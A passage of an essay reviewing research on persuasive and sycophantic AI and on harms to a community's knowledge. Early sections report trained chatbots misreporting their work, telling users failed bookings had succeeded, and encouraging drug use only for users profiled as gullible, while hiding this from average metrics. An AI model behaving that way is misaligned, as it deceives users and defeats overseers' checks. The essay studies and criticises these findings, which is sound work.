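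The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another AI system simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winner. In a second version, which usually worked better, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout.

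The table gives results for this second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50 per cent. The last two columns show how often a separate AI checker found misrepresentation in the pitches, or disinformation in the statements and posts.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
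|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The simulated audience members saw only the messages, not the material behind them, so an invented detail could persuade them with no risk of being checked.

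El and Zou call this trade-off Moloch's Bargain, or "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment". Their most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The same calculation for Qwen's sales pitches gives an increase of 40 per cent, or only about four extra pitches. Llama's posts got more attention while becoming less misleading.

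Some of the headline figures the paper pairs also need careful reading. The 6.3 per cent rise in sales and the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the figures for votes and election disinformation come from different models.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Training for success often increased misleading content, by an amount that depended on the audience.

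At least some of the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). But El and Zou's warning about a "race to the bottom" is a prediction, because the experiments didn't include rival companies that kept retraining their models to beat each other.

### Training for a thumbs-up

El and Zou's audience chose between messages from strangers, whereas a chatbot gets ratings from the people it is talking to and may know a good deal about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and training until the ratings stopped improving.

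In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly for supporting them. The original model almost never encouraged such behaviour, but it began to do so within a few rounds of training.

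Real users would often give better feedback than this. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave nearly everyone else suitable advice, because it had learned to give each group the responses that group rated highly.

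A company that looked only at averages could easily miss this. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI system to remove harmful conversations before training worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations but led the chatbot to discourage people from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

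Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and designed the settings so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. We therefore can't infer from the results how often commercial chatbots behave like this. But the results show that training can produce deception nobody asked for, even in a model already trained to be safe.

### Sycophancy

A milder result of training for approval is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure it in several ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists whether a system agrees with false claims, takes the user's side in personal conflicts, supports their political views and accepts how they frame a situation. A system may do some of these much more than others.

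*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models giving personal advice affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51 per cent of the time on average.

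The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read either a reply that supported them or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a supportive or an unsupportive chatbot. Those with the supportive chatbot were afterwards 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

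Across the experiments, people rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They were also more inclined to trust the chatbot that agreed with them and about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A company that relied on these ratings would conclude that the supportive chatbot gave better advice.

But nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts from people's own lives, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The experiments also compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral chatbot or a group without AI. Part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

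Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a puzzle with a correct answer. Participants had to work out the hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and saw another sequence from a chatbot. In this kind of puzzle, many people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, although the sequence fits the true rule just as well.

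Only 5.9 per cent of people who used ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one that researchers had told to be sycophantic.

Batista and Griffiths prove that even perfect reasoners can have this problem if they don't know how the chatbot picks its examples. Suppose there are 100 possible sequences. The narrow rule allows 10 of them, the broad rule allows all 100, and a person thinks the two rules equally likely. If the chatbot picks a sequence at random from those that fit the narrow rule, she will think it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. Her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second example raises it to 99 per cent.

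If she had guessed the broad rule, the chatbot would have picked examples to fit that one instead. People like her become surer of whichever rule they happened to guess. But if half of them start with each guess, their average confidence in the narrow rule stays at 50 per cent after the first example, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery in the experiment. Of the people who used a chatbot told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule, slightly more than with the ordinary chatbot. The advantage of random sequences may be somewhat exaggerated, because more people in that group left before the end, and those who were struggling may have been the most likely to leave.

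### Do people want more agreement?

If people always preferred more agreement, training for approval would keep pushing chatbots towards sycophancy. Recent experiments suggest that there is a limit.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions while a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers. Its final accuracy was 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, 81.9 per cent with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7 per cent with instructions to agree and validate. On ordinary questions without pressure, its accuracy was about the same whatever the instructions.

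Two hundred people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The very agreeable version got no better ratings than the ordinary one. In a separate experiment on writing emails, the version people used did not detectably affect the quality of the final email.

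Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so these results don't prove that people disliked accuracy. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. If so, developers could perhaps make it more popular by changing its tone without changing its judgements.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides more evidence of a limit, and the best evidence that sycophantic advice can still help people. Its 1,510 participants each made ten out of 30 kinds of decision, such as estimating someone's tax bill, investing money or choosing how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

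The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On questions with right answers, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

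With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent and the benefit of talking to it disappeared, at least as measured by how close together people ended up. People also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, but that there had been no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

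They suggest that people learn something from a sycophantic adviser by allowing for its bias, much as the judge in the earlier model allows for the prosecutor's. Even an agreeable chatbot's replies may contain a fact or an objection the person had missed. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leanings than others did. This fits the explanation, because they have had more practice discounting the chatbot's agreement.

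This contradicts Cheng and colleagues less than it seems to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one. People may also find it harder to discount a chatbot's agreement about a quarrel with a friend than about a tax question, because they badly want to have been right in the quarrel. In both studies, making the chatbot more supportive moved people towards what they already thought.

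On this evidence, ratings don't reward ever more sycophancy, but they do little to reduce the current amount. They also reward some real improvements. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o, although the newer model didn't agree with them more. Approval and benefit are most likely to go together when users can tell good advice from bad in time for their ratings to reflect it.

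### Can a system without motives have a vice?

A chatbot that regularly makes people more confident in their false beliefs seems to have a stable disposition that is bad for knowledge. If a disposition can be a vice because of its effects, even without bad motives, then sycophancy may be one.

DeVilling's account of the "polite liar" supports something like this view. A model with no access to delivery records may confidently reply, when asked about a parcel, that it will arrive in three to five days. DeVilling connects this with what Frankfurt called bullshit, and argues that training for approval can produce it without a bullshitter. The training rewards approval whether or not the answer is true, so we don't need to suppose that the model has any attitude of its own.

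DeVilling also describes virtues as patterns in what a system produces. A humble model would sound less certain when its evidence was weaker, and would decline to answer when it had none. Accurate internal estimates are not enough for this. A model might be right 70 per cent of the time when it assigns an answer a 70 per cent probability, yet state all of those answers as fact, so that users could not tell which to doubt.

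The paper is conceptual and has no new data, and its claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong. Human raters notice some mistakes, and a chatbot trained partly on their preferences made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more accurate. A safer claim is that this training rewards truth only as far as people recognise and like it.

A more general problem with judging by effects alone is that it counts too many things as virtuous or vicious. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low reliably gives people false beliefs, but nobody would call it vicious. Reliabilists might reply that they already count good eyesight as a virtue, though eyesight has no motives. But that virtue belongs to the person who sees well, and we don't attribute virtues to a good pair of glasses.

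It is also hard to say what has the disposition to be sycophantic. Naveed and Fain changed how easily a model gave in to pressure by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model. The sycophancy belonged to the model and its instructions together, and whoever wrote the instructions could have quickly removed much of it.

Perhaps, then, the vice belongs to people. A speaker at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting held in July, asked whether combining many people's preferences in training could produce a collective epistemic vice, one that doesn't require the AI system to be an agent. The suggestion is appealing because none of the raters needs to have done anything wrong. Each may have preferred the friendlier of two answers, and the resulting system could still flatter millions of people.

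However, the raters hardly form a group that could have a vice. They mostly don't know each other, and the company decides what happens to their ratings. It also chooses what to measure, can find out what the training has done, and can change the measure. Harris's idea of communicative recklessness seems to fit a company that knows its chatbot misleads people and keeps training it on the same ratings. A company that had no reason to expect the problem would have made a mistake, but it wouldn't be reckless.

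Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users like it, and a company that acted alone might lose customers to competitors. That may reduce how much we blame any one company, but it doesn't improve the advice its chatbot gives.

Clark (2025), in *High Tech Touts*, is more concerned with how such systems affect their users' characters. Clark argues that marketing can strengthen the desires and habits of mind it appeals to, and calls this "poisonous persuasion". AI systems that use whatever "clicks" and "sells" may gradually weaken people's ability to recognise what deserves their attention and to stay with it. If Clark is right, a system could encourage vices in its users without having any itself. This is a philosophical argument, and most of the experiments above were too short to test it.

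Finally, one could say that "vice" is the wrong word. Responsibilists could point out that a system without motives has no bad ones, and that it makes little sense to say it ought to care about the truth if it can't care about anything. Its traits also seem to fail Cassam's test that a vice must be open to reasonable criticism.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it often justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's own well-being. We would criticise a person for this as motivated reasoning. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence that the model has motives.

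For current systems, it seems better to speak of a harmful disposition and keep "vice" for the people and companies responsible. This lets us say that sycophancy is stable and bad for knowledge without suggesting that the chatbot is to blame. If a traveller arrives at the airport and finds that her booking never went through, she has good reason to criticise the company that trained its assistant on customer ratings and didn't check what it was telling people.

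## What harm to a community do ordinary measures of success miss?

A company that compared its assistant's confirmations with its booking records would soon find the false ones. But it could check every conversation and still miss other damage, because that damage shows up only across many people or many conversations.

### What the usual measures record

Researchers and companies mostly judge persuasive or popular systems by four kinds of figure:

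| Measure | What it counts | What can happen while it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change after one conversation | How far a person's answer moves, often on a scale from 0 to 100 | A rival moves the person back the next day |
| Engagement per user | Clicks, replies or minutes spent | The extra minutes come from time people used to spend on better sources |
| Ratings | How much people like a reply | People become surer of mistakes they had already made |
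| Win rate | How often an audience picks one message over another | Every competitor becomes more misleading |

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual persuasion experiment, in which a person rates a claim, receives a persuasive message and rates the claim again. This shows whether the person's belief changed, but not what happens when they next talk to a neighbour.

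Because every win is somebody else's loss, the average win rate among competitors is always 50 per cent, however misleading their pitches become. El and Zou's trained models usually beat the original ones, but if every seller had used the same training, nobody would have won more often than before.

A system's ratings might fall as it becomes better for the community. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that an assistant designed to encourage critical thinking might mention minority views, and users might find this irrelevant or pedantic.

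People often use such figures to predict what a system will do once everyone has it. This works only if one person's result doesn't depend on what other people receive, an assumption statisticians call no interference. The assumption is reasonable for a headache pill, since my pill does nothing for your headache. It fails for many vaccines, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect their neighbours. Persuasion is more like a vaccine, because people talk to each other.

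Suppose that reading a leaflet raises a person's support for a new reservoir by 5 points, and that talking with neighbours who have read it raises anyone's support by up to 4 points, in proportion to the share of neighbours who have read it. In a trial that gives the leaflet to half the town, readers gain 5 + 2 = 7 points and everyone else gains 2, so the measured difference is 5 points. If the whole town gets the leaflet, support rises by 9 points.

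### Two successful campaigns

A trial can also make a campaign look far more effective than it will be. Imagine that average support for the reservoir is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The campaign in favour tests its chatbot on some residents, compares them with others who heard nothing, and finds a gain of 5 points. The campaign against does the same and finds a gain of 5 points for its own side. Then both campaigns talk to everyone. If their effects simply add up, support will be as follows:

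| | Campaign against is silent | Campaign against runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Campaign in favour is silent** | 50 | 45 |
| **Campaign in favour runs** | 55 | 50 |

When both campaigns run their chatbots, opinion ends up where it started. Both trials were still correct, because either campaign would lose 5 points if it alone stopped. So each has a good reason to continue and can truthfully tell its donors that its chatbot works.

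If each campaign takes ten minutes of each resident's time and the town has 10,000 residents, the town loses more than 3,300 hours to the two campaigns. If each side also accuses the other of lying, residents may be slower to believe the water engineers next year. Neither trial would have recorded the lost time or any loss of trust, since neither campaign had any reason to ask about them.

The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds this kind of cancelling out reassuring. He argues that anyone persuaded in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. That seems a good reason not to expect huge swings in opinion, but the community still loses time and trust.

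It's also possible that the residents have learned something. Someone who supported the reservoir for a bad reason may now oppose it for a good one, while a neighbour has switched from opposing it to supporting it, and the average level of support won't show either change. To find out whether people have learned anything, the researchers would have to test what they know about the reservoir as well as ask whether they want it.

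Researchers could measure the combined effect by randomly dividing a large number of towns into four groups that receive neither campaign, only the first, only the second, or both. Vaccine researchers have similarly randomised whole communities to find out how far vaccinating some people protects the rest. But each town then counts as roughly one participant, so the experiment is much more expensive than a trial on individuals, and it still won't detect harm that takes years to appear.

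### When good arguments lose their force

Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then someone tells you a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but the way it looks is no longer a good reason to think so. Epistemologists call this undercutting defeat, which means losing justification for a belief by learning that the way you formed it may be unreliable.

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that persuasive AI could have this effect on arguments in general. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

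1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Because of technical problems in training, it is plausible that these systems won't be reliably truthful.
3. Highly persuasive arguments written by AI will therefore be common, and many will have false conclusions.
4. Once that happens, finding an argument convincing will no longer be a good enough reason to believe its conclusion, so we will lose our warrant, or justification, for beliefs we formed through argument.

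The first step is uncertain. AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, but only when the AI could write much more and much faster than the debaters. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) suspects that changing people's minds is so difficult that no future technology will be dramatically better at it.

However, the argument may not need the first step. It depends on how much more often people meet convincing arguments for true claims than for false ones. The following numbers are invented. In each row, a resident starts 50 per cent confident in a claim, meets a convincing argument for it, and updates by Bayes's theorem.

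| Situation | Chance of meeting a convincing argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| AI makes only true claims more convincing | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| AI makes all claims more convincing | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| AI only makes it easier to argue for false claims | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the second row, AI has made people much more persuasive and arguments have become better evidence. In the last row, the best arguments are no more convincing than before, but hearing one gives the resident no evidence. So Deller's second step matters more than the first. AI systems don't have to be superhuman to cause this harm if they argue as well for falsehoods as for truths. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-4o was about equally good at arguing for and against conspiracy theories until researchers told it to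 be accurate.

The last step seems too broad. If a shopkeeper hears that a fifth of the twenty-pound notes in town are fake, she can no longer trust a note just because it looks right, but she can hold it up to the light, and she needn't worry about notes that came straight from her bank. Likewise, some arguments are easy to check. McKenna notes that, with enough training, we can assess a purely logical or conceptual argument without knowing who made it, and that people with the right knowledge can check factual premises for themselves. And if the town has known an engineer for twenty years, people have a reason to trust her figures apart from how convincing she sounds.

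Another reason to narrow Deller's conclusion is that it rests on an argument itself. If abundant persuasive arguments undermined every belief formed by argument, they would undermine this one too. More plausibly, they undermine beliefs that rest on arguments people can't check, from sources they don't know. That still includes much of what most of us believe about medicine, economics and foreign countries.

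McKenna rejects the claim that being persuaded by AI is irrational. If a chatbot gives someone several good arguments against raising taxes on the rich, and she thinks about them and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise, she has responded to new evidence. When she can't check the evidence, she has to rely on the source. AI can be unreliable, but people also lie and make mistakes. McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI less than people, at least when the people deploying it mean well.

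The disagreement is mostly about facts. McKenna allows that the answer would change if AI systems were typically far less reliable than people, and Deller thinks it plausible that highly persuasive systems will be unreliable. On either view, some systems could be trustworthy and others not, in which case people would need a way to tell them apart.

Tests of individual persuaders would miss this kind of harm because it falls on whoever speaks next. For example, the honest engineer might present a sound argument to someone who has spent the past year talking to unreliable chatbots, each of which may have had an excellent record in its own trial. The listener would now be right to be only 51 per cent confident, when she would once have been right to be 75 per cent confident.

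Misleading arguments can harm a community even when nobody's opinion changes. A resident who believes something true because of an argument may learn how many misleading arguments are circulating, and keep the belief without still having a good reason for it. On most accounts of knowledge, she no longer knows it, but a survey would show the same belief as before.

### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna worries mainly about the supply of arguments. Nobody can think of every consideration for and against a policy, so people get arguments from each other and from universities, think tanks and the media. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments". It works well if it gives people a fair sample, with the central arguments on every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones.

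In ordinary language, a sophist is someone who argues cleverly for any conclusion. McKenna compares AI systems to sophists because they will produce a case for or against eating meat on request. An AI system can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, much faster than a human sophist could write them. Only a few companies have the money, equipment and skill to build the leading systems, and McKenna concludes that these companies could come to decide which arguments most people encounter.

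The number of arguments on each side can matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 arguments for the new reservoir and 100 against it are in circulation, all equally good. A resident who reads ten at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing only arguments in favour. A company then adds 1,800 arguments in favour, of the same quality. Now 95 per cent of the arguments are in favour, and the resident's chance of seeing only those is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

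All the added arguments could be honest and accurate, and readers might rate them highly. As with the tobacco propagandist's genuine studies, checking the arguments one by one would reveal no problem. McKenna points out that the imbalance could arise even if the company meant well, because it might be wrong about which arguments are sound.

An obvious reply is that anyone can use these models to argue their side. A residents' group that could never afford a researcher can now get a decent case against the reservoir in a few minutes. McKenna is right that ordinary people can't build a leading model, but many can use one, so arguments could come from a wider range of people than when only rich organisations could pay for them.

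Still, writing an argument doesn't get anyone to read it. If most residents ask one of the same few chatbots about the reservoir, the content of the default answers will matter more than a leaflet from the residents' group. Marchal and colleagues worry that widely used systems with similar training could produce "monocultures", in which people frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. They also warn that AI agents might produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. A reader could then mistake content from one source for agreement among several.

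We don't know how much influence a company could have in this way. In the eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion barely moved opinion and made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased. But users may find it harder to notice an argument the chatbot keeps leaving out than one it keeps making.

### Checking less

People have some protection against bad arguments because they monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. Dan Sperber and colleagues call the mental processes that do this *epistemic vigilance*. According to Maynard's summary in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), people notice whether a speaker seems competent and well-meaning, has been reliable before, and hesitates, and whether what the speaker says fits with what they already know. If nothing prompts a doubt, they provisionally accept what they hear, because examining everything would take too much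 effort.

Maynard proposes that chatbots may get past this protection without deceiving anyone, because they have "honest non-signals". These are qualities that a chatbot really has but that don't carry the information they would carry in a person. Someone who speaks fluently about water chemistry has usually studied it, whereas a language model is equally fluent when it is wrong. Patient attention to your problem takes effort for a person and suggests goodwill, but it takes almost no effort for a chatbot. A chatbot also earns no commission, although the company that runs it may.

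People have learned to discount boasts in advertisements because they know that boasting is easy and that the advertiser wants their money. Maynard thinks a chatbot's fluency is harder to discount, since a human expert would have had to work to produce the same text.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that researchers could test. It doesn't imply that trusting a chatbot is always bad. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be much better off accepting reasonable legal information without much scrutiny. Maynard worries that the habit carries over to subjects on which the chatbot is less accurate.

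A more accurate system can leave people with more false beliefs if they catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose that one chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and its users catch half of its mistakes, so they end up with false beliefs from 5 per cent of its answers. A second chatbot is right 94 per cent of the time but sounds so dependable that users catch only a tenth of its mistakes, so they end up with false beliefs from 5.4 per cent. The second chatbot would still win a comparison based on accuracy alone.

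A small fall in how often individuals spot mistakes could be very serious for a town. Imagine that a chatbot gives 100 residents the same wrong answer about the reservoir. If each has a 5 per cent chance of spotting the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If the residents get used to trusting the chatbot and each one's chance drops to 0.5 per cent, the town's chance falls to about 39 per cent. A trial on individuals would show only the drop of 4.5 percentage points in each person's chance, which might not seem alarming. The example assumes that residents check independently and that whoever spots the mistake can warn the others.

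*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a more extreme form of dependence, in which a person believes something mainly because an AI system endorsed it. This can be harmless, as when someone accepts a chatbot's suggestion about where to shop. The paper distinguishes offloading that affects one belief or decision from offloading that changes a wider network of beliefs. For example, a resident who accepts a chatbot's view of which scientists to trust may later base many beliefs about water, food and medicine on that view.

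McKenna considers a related worry inspired by John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. If everyone relied on summaries written by AI, there might eventually be nobody who had read the evidence and could explain it. McKenna is unsure about this worry, because it isn't clear why a tool that summarises evidence would stop people from examining it for themselves.

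*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone. People who give up sooner will probably also check claims less. But the trials don't show that a whole society would lose the ability to evaluate evidence, and some people may keep up the skill because others will pay for it.

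### Are people too hard to fool?

One reply to all these worries is that people are much less gullible than those worries imply. Hugo Mercier has collected extensive evidence that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. As McKenna summarises the view, evolution has made people alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, so advertising and propaganda typically have little or no effect on attitudes.

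This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon be able to convince most people of anything. It does less to answer Deller's worry about arguments, because people who are hard to fool may also be hard to inform. If a town responds to a flood of misleading arguments by distrusting all arguments, it avoids many false beliefs but also ignores its engineers.

The experiments on persuasive AI give Mercier mixed support. People learned to resist Claude's wrong answers in the quiz, but they didn't seem to penalise inaccuracy when an AI made dozens of claims about politics. Vigilance probably works best when people get feedback. Maynard accepts that much of vigilance is learned, and that people may adjust to chatbots as they did to advertising in the twentieth century.

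Stafford goes further and argues that the research on AI persuasion is good news. In a study of the 2024 American presidential election by Lin and colleagues, the AI systems most often used politeness and evidence, though Stafford notes that the researchers had told them to make a respectful case based on arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues compared several strategies and found that giving people facts and evidence worked best. So language models persuade in the same way that people do, without any magic words.

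Stafford considers the objection that rival sides will compete to find convenient facts, then invent them, and finally try to corrupt the institutions that produce facts. He admits that this feels "worryingly like it happens already", but he doesn't think people would keep trusting models that misled them. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, but that hasn't let them persuade anyone of whatever they like. He thinks those whose case best fits the truth will have the advantage in the long run.

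He seems right that responding to evidence is a sign of rationality. But listeners, like the policymakers in the tobacco model, can respond well to every fact they hear and still reach the wrong conclusion if someone else has chosen the facts.

His point about trust is more complicated, because the safeguard he relies on is close to the harm Deller describes. When a chatbot misleads people, they may well trust it less. If they know which chatbot it was, they can switch to a better one, which gives companies a reason to make their chatbots accurate. If they know only that some chatbots are misleading, they may trust accurate ones less too. Whether falling trust protects a community therefore depends on whether people can tell which sources are misleading. A trial of a single chatbot can't show this, because participants have no other chatbot to compare it with.

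### Measuring a whole community

Alvin Goldman, who introduced reliabilism, also proposed a way to judge social practices. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he says that a practice has *veritistic value* if it leads people towards true beliefs. For a question with two possible answers, we can score each person by their confidence in the true one. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of the truth scores 0.8, and someone with no idea scores 0.5. If *cᵢ* is the score of person *i*, the score for a community of *n* people is the average:

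*V* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*) / *n*

Measuring by *V* corrects one fault of the usual persuasion measures. Suppose the water is safe, and one campaign makes everyone 5 percentage points more confident of that while another makes everyone 5 points less confident. Both campaigns would report a 5-point gain from their trials. But the first adds 0.05 to *V* and the second subtracts 0.05, so their combined effect on *V* is zero.

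The proportion of correct answers in the quiz is a simple, small-scale version of *V*, and it was no higher for people who chatted with Claude than for people working alone. Surveys of public knowledge measure something similar for larger populations. But nobody seems to have tracked *V* for a whole town or country across the questions that matter to it.

Such scoring would be difficult, partly because someone would have to decide which questions matter and what the true answers are. In McKenna's example, a public health service uses AI to promote a new vaccine. People who think the vaccine does more harm than good will see this as propaganda and may campaign against it. They would reject the scoring for the same reason.

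Goldman's measure also counts true beliefs whether or not people have good reasons for them, so it would miss undercutting defeat when people lose their good reasons for a belief but still hold it. Because it averages over individuals, it would rise as the town's voters followed the visiting engineer, even though their majority vote became less reliable.

Moore and colleagues developed PersuasionTrace, a more detailed measure of single conversations that records a person's belief after every message from the persuader. They analyzed 255 conversations between people and GPT-5. They sorted the belief records from 84 of these by shape and found that people fell into two groups of similar size. One group barely moved, by 0.04 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The other moved by 0.44, with a large early shift that partly reversed before the end. Measuring belief only before and after the conversation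 would miss this reversal.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims people discussed were matters of opinion, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so there was no correct belief to compare the results with. Asking people repeatedly may also encourage them to give consistent answers. Each person had only one conversation, so the results don't show what people later believed or told anyone else.

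Their work also shows what can go wrong when researchers use AI systems to stand in for people. They compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that simply repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing listeners changed their ratings more in response to the bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments. One simulated listener rated a claim about internet censorship at 3 per cent and hardly changed its rating after hearing GPT-5's arguments, but raised it to 92 per cent after hearing the assertion.

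Moore and colleagues also built a listener with an explicit network of connected beliefs, which it updated after each message. The naive persuader changed this listener's beliefs less than GPT-5 did, and another AI system rated the listener's behaviour about as humanlike as that of real people (81 out of 100, compared with 80). But it matched particular people's final beliefs only slightly better than the other simulated listeners did.

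Marchal and colleagues suggest testing AI agents in simulated communities before releasing them. Researchers might, for instance, create a social network full of AI agents, have someone try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and see whether the community notices and corrects the record. Such a test could detect harm that no single conversation would reveal. But if the simulated residents believe whatever anyone repeats to them, we will learn little about a real town.

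Marchal and colleagues also propose following users over long periods and observing how a new AI agent affects shared stores of knowledge, such as encyclopedias. They present these as ideas for future work and say that how to measure a community's epistemic health is still an open problem.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, identify three ways in which AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs. It could persuade or manipulate people, lead them to hand over too much of their thinking, and narrow the range of ideas as people and AI systems learn from each other's output. They collect the evidence for each and analyse how the three are likely to amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to persuade, and may then publish the claim they accepted where the next AI system will learn it. Studies of persuasion alone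 or dependence alone would underestimate the damage from this cycle. Yang and colleagues say that feedback between people and AI is already making ideas more alike, but they treat society splitting into separate camps as only a possibility.

These approaches would detect different harms:

| Harm | Goldman's measure | PersuasionTrace | Long-term study of whole towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns cancel out at great cost | Shows that nobody is better informed, but not the cost | No | Yes, if some towns get both campaigns and researchers record time and trust |
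| Good arguments lose their force | Only if people become less confident in truths | Partly, if researchers repeat the same honest arguments over several years | Yes, if researchers also test trust in honest speakers |
| A few companies supply most arguments | Only once it affects beliefs | No | Yes, if researchers record where people's arguments come from |
| People check less | Only once mistakes spread | No | Yes, if researchers test whether people notice mistakes |

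The study in the last column looks best, but it would be slow and expensive. Marchal and colleagues warn that the loss of thinking skills may take years to appear, and that AI is changing fast enough to make any long study out of date. A five-year study of a group of towns, for example, might describe the effects of a chatbot that people no longer use.
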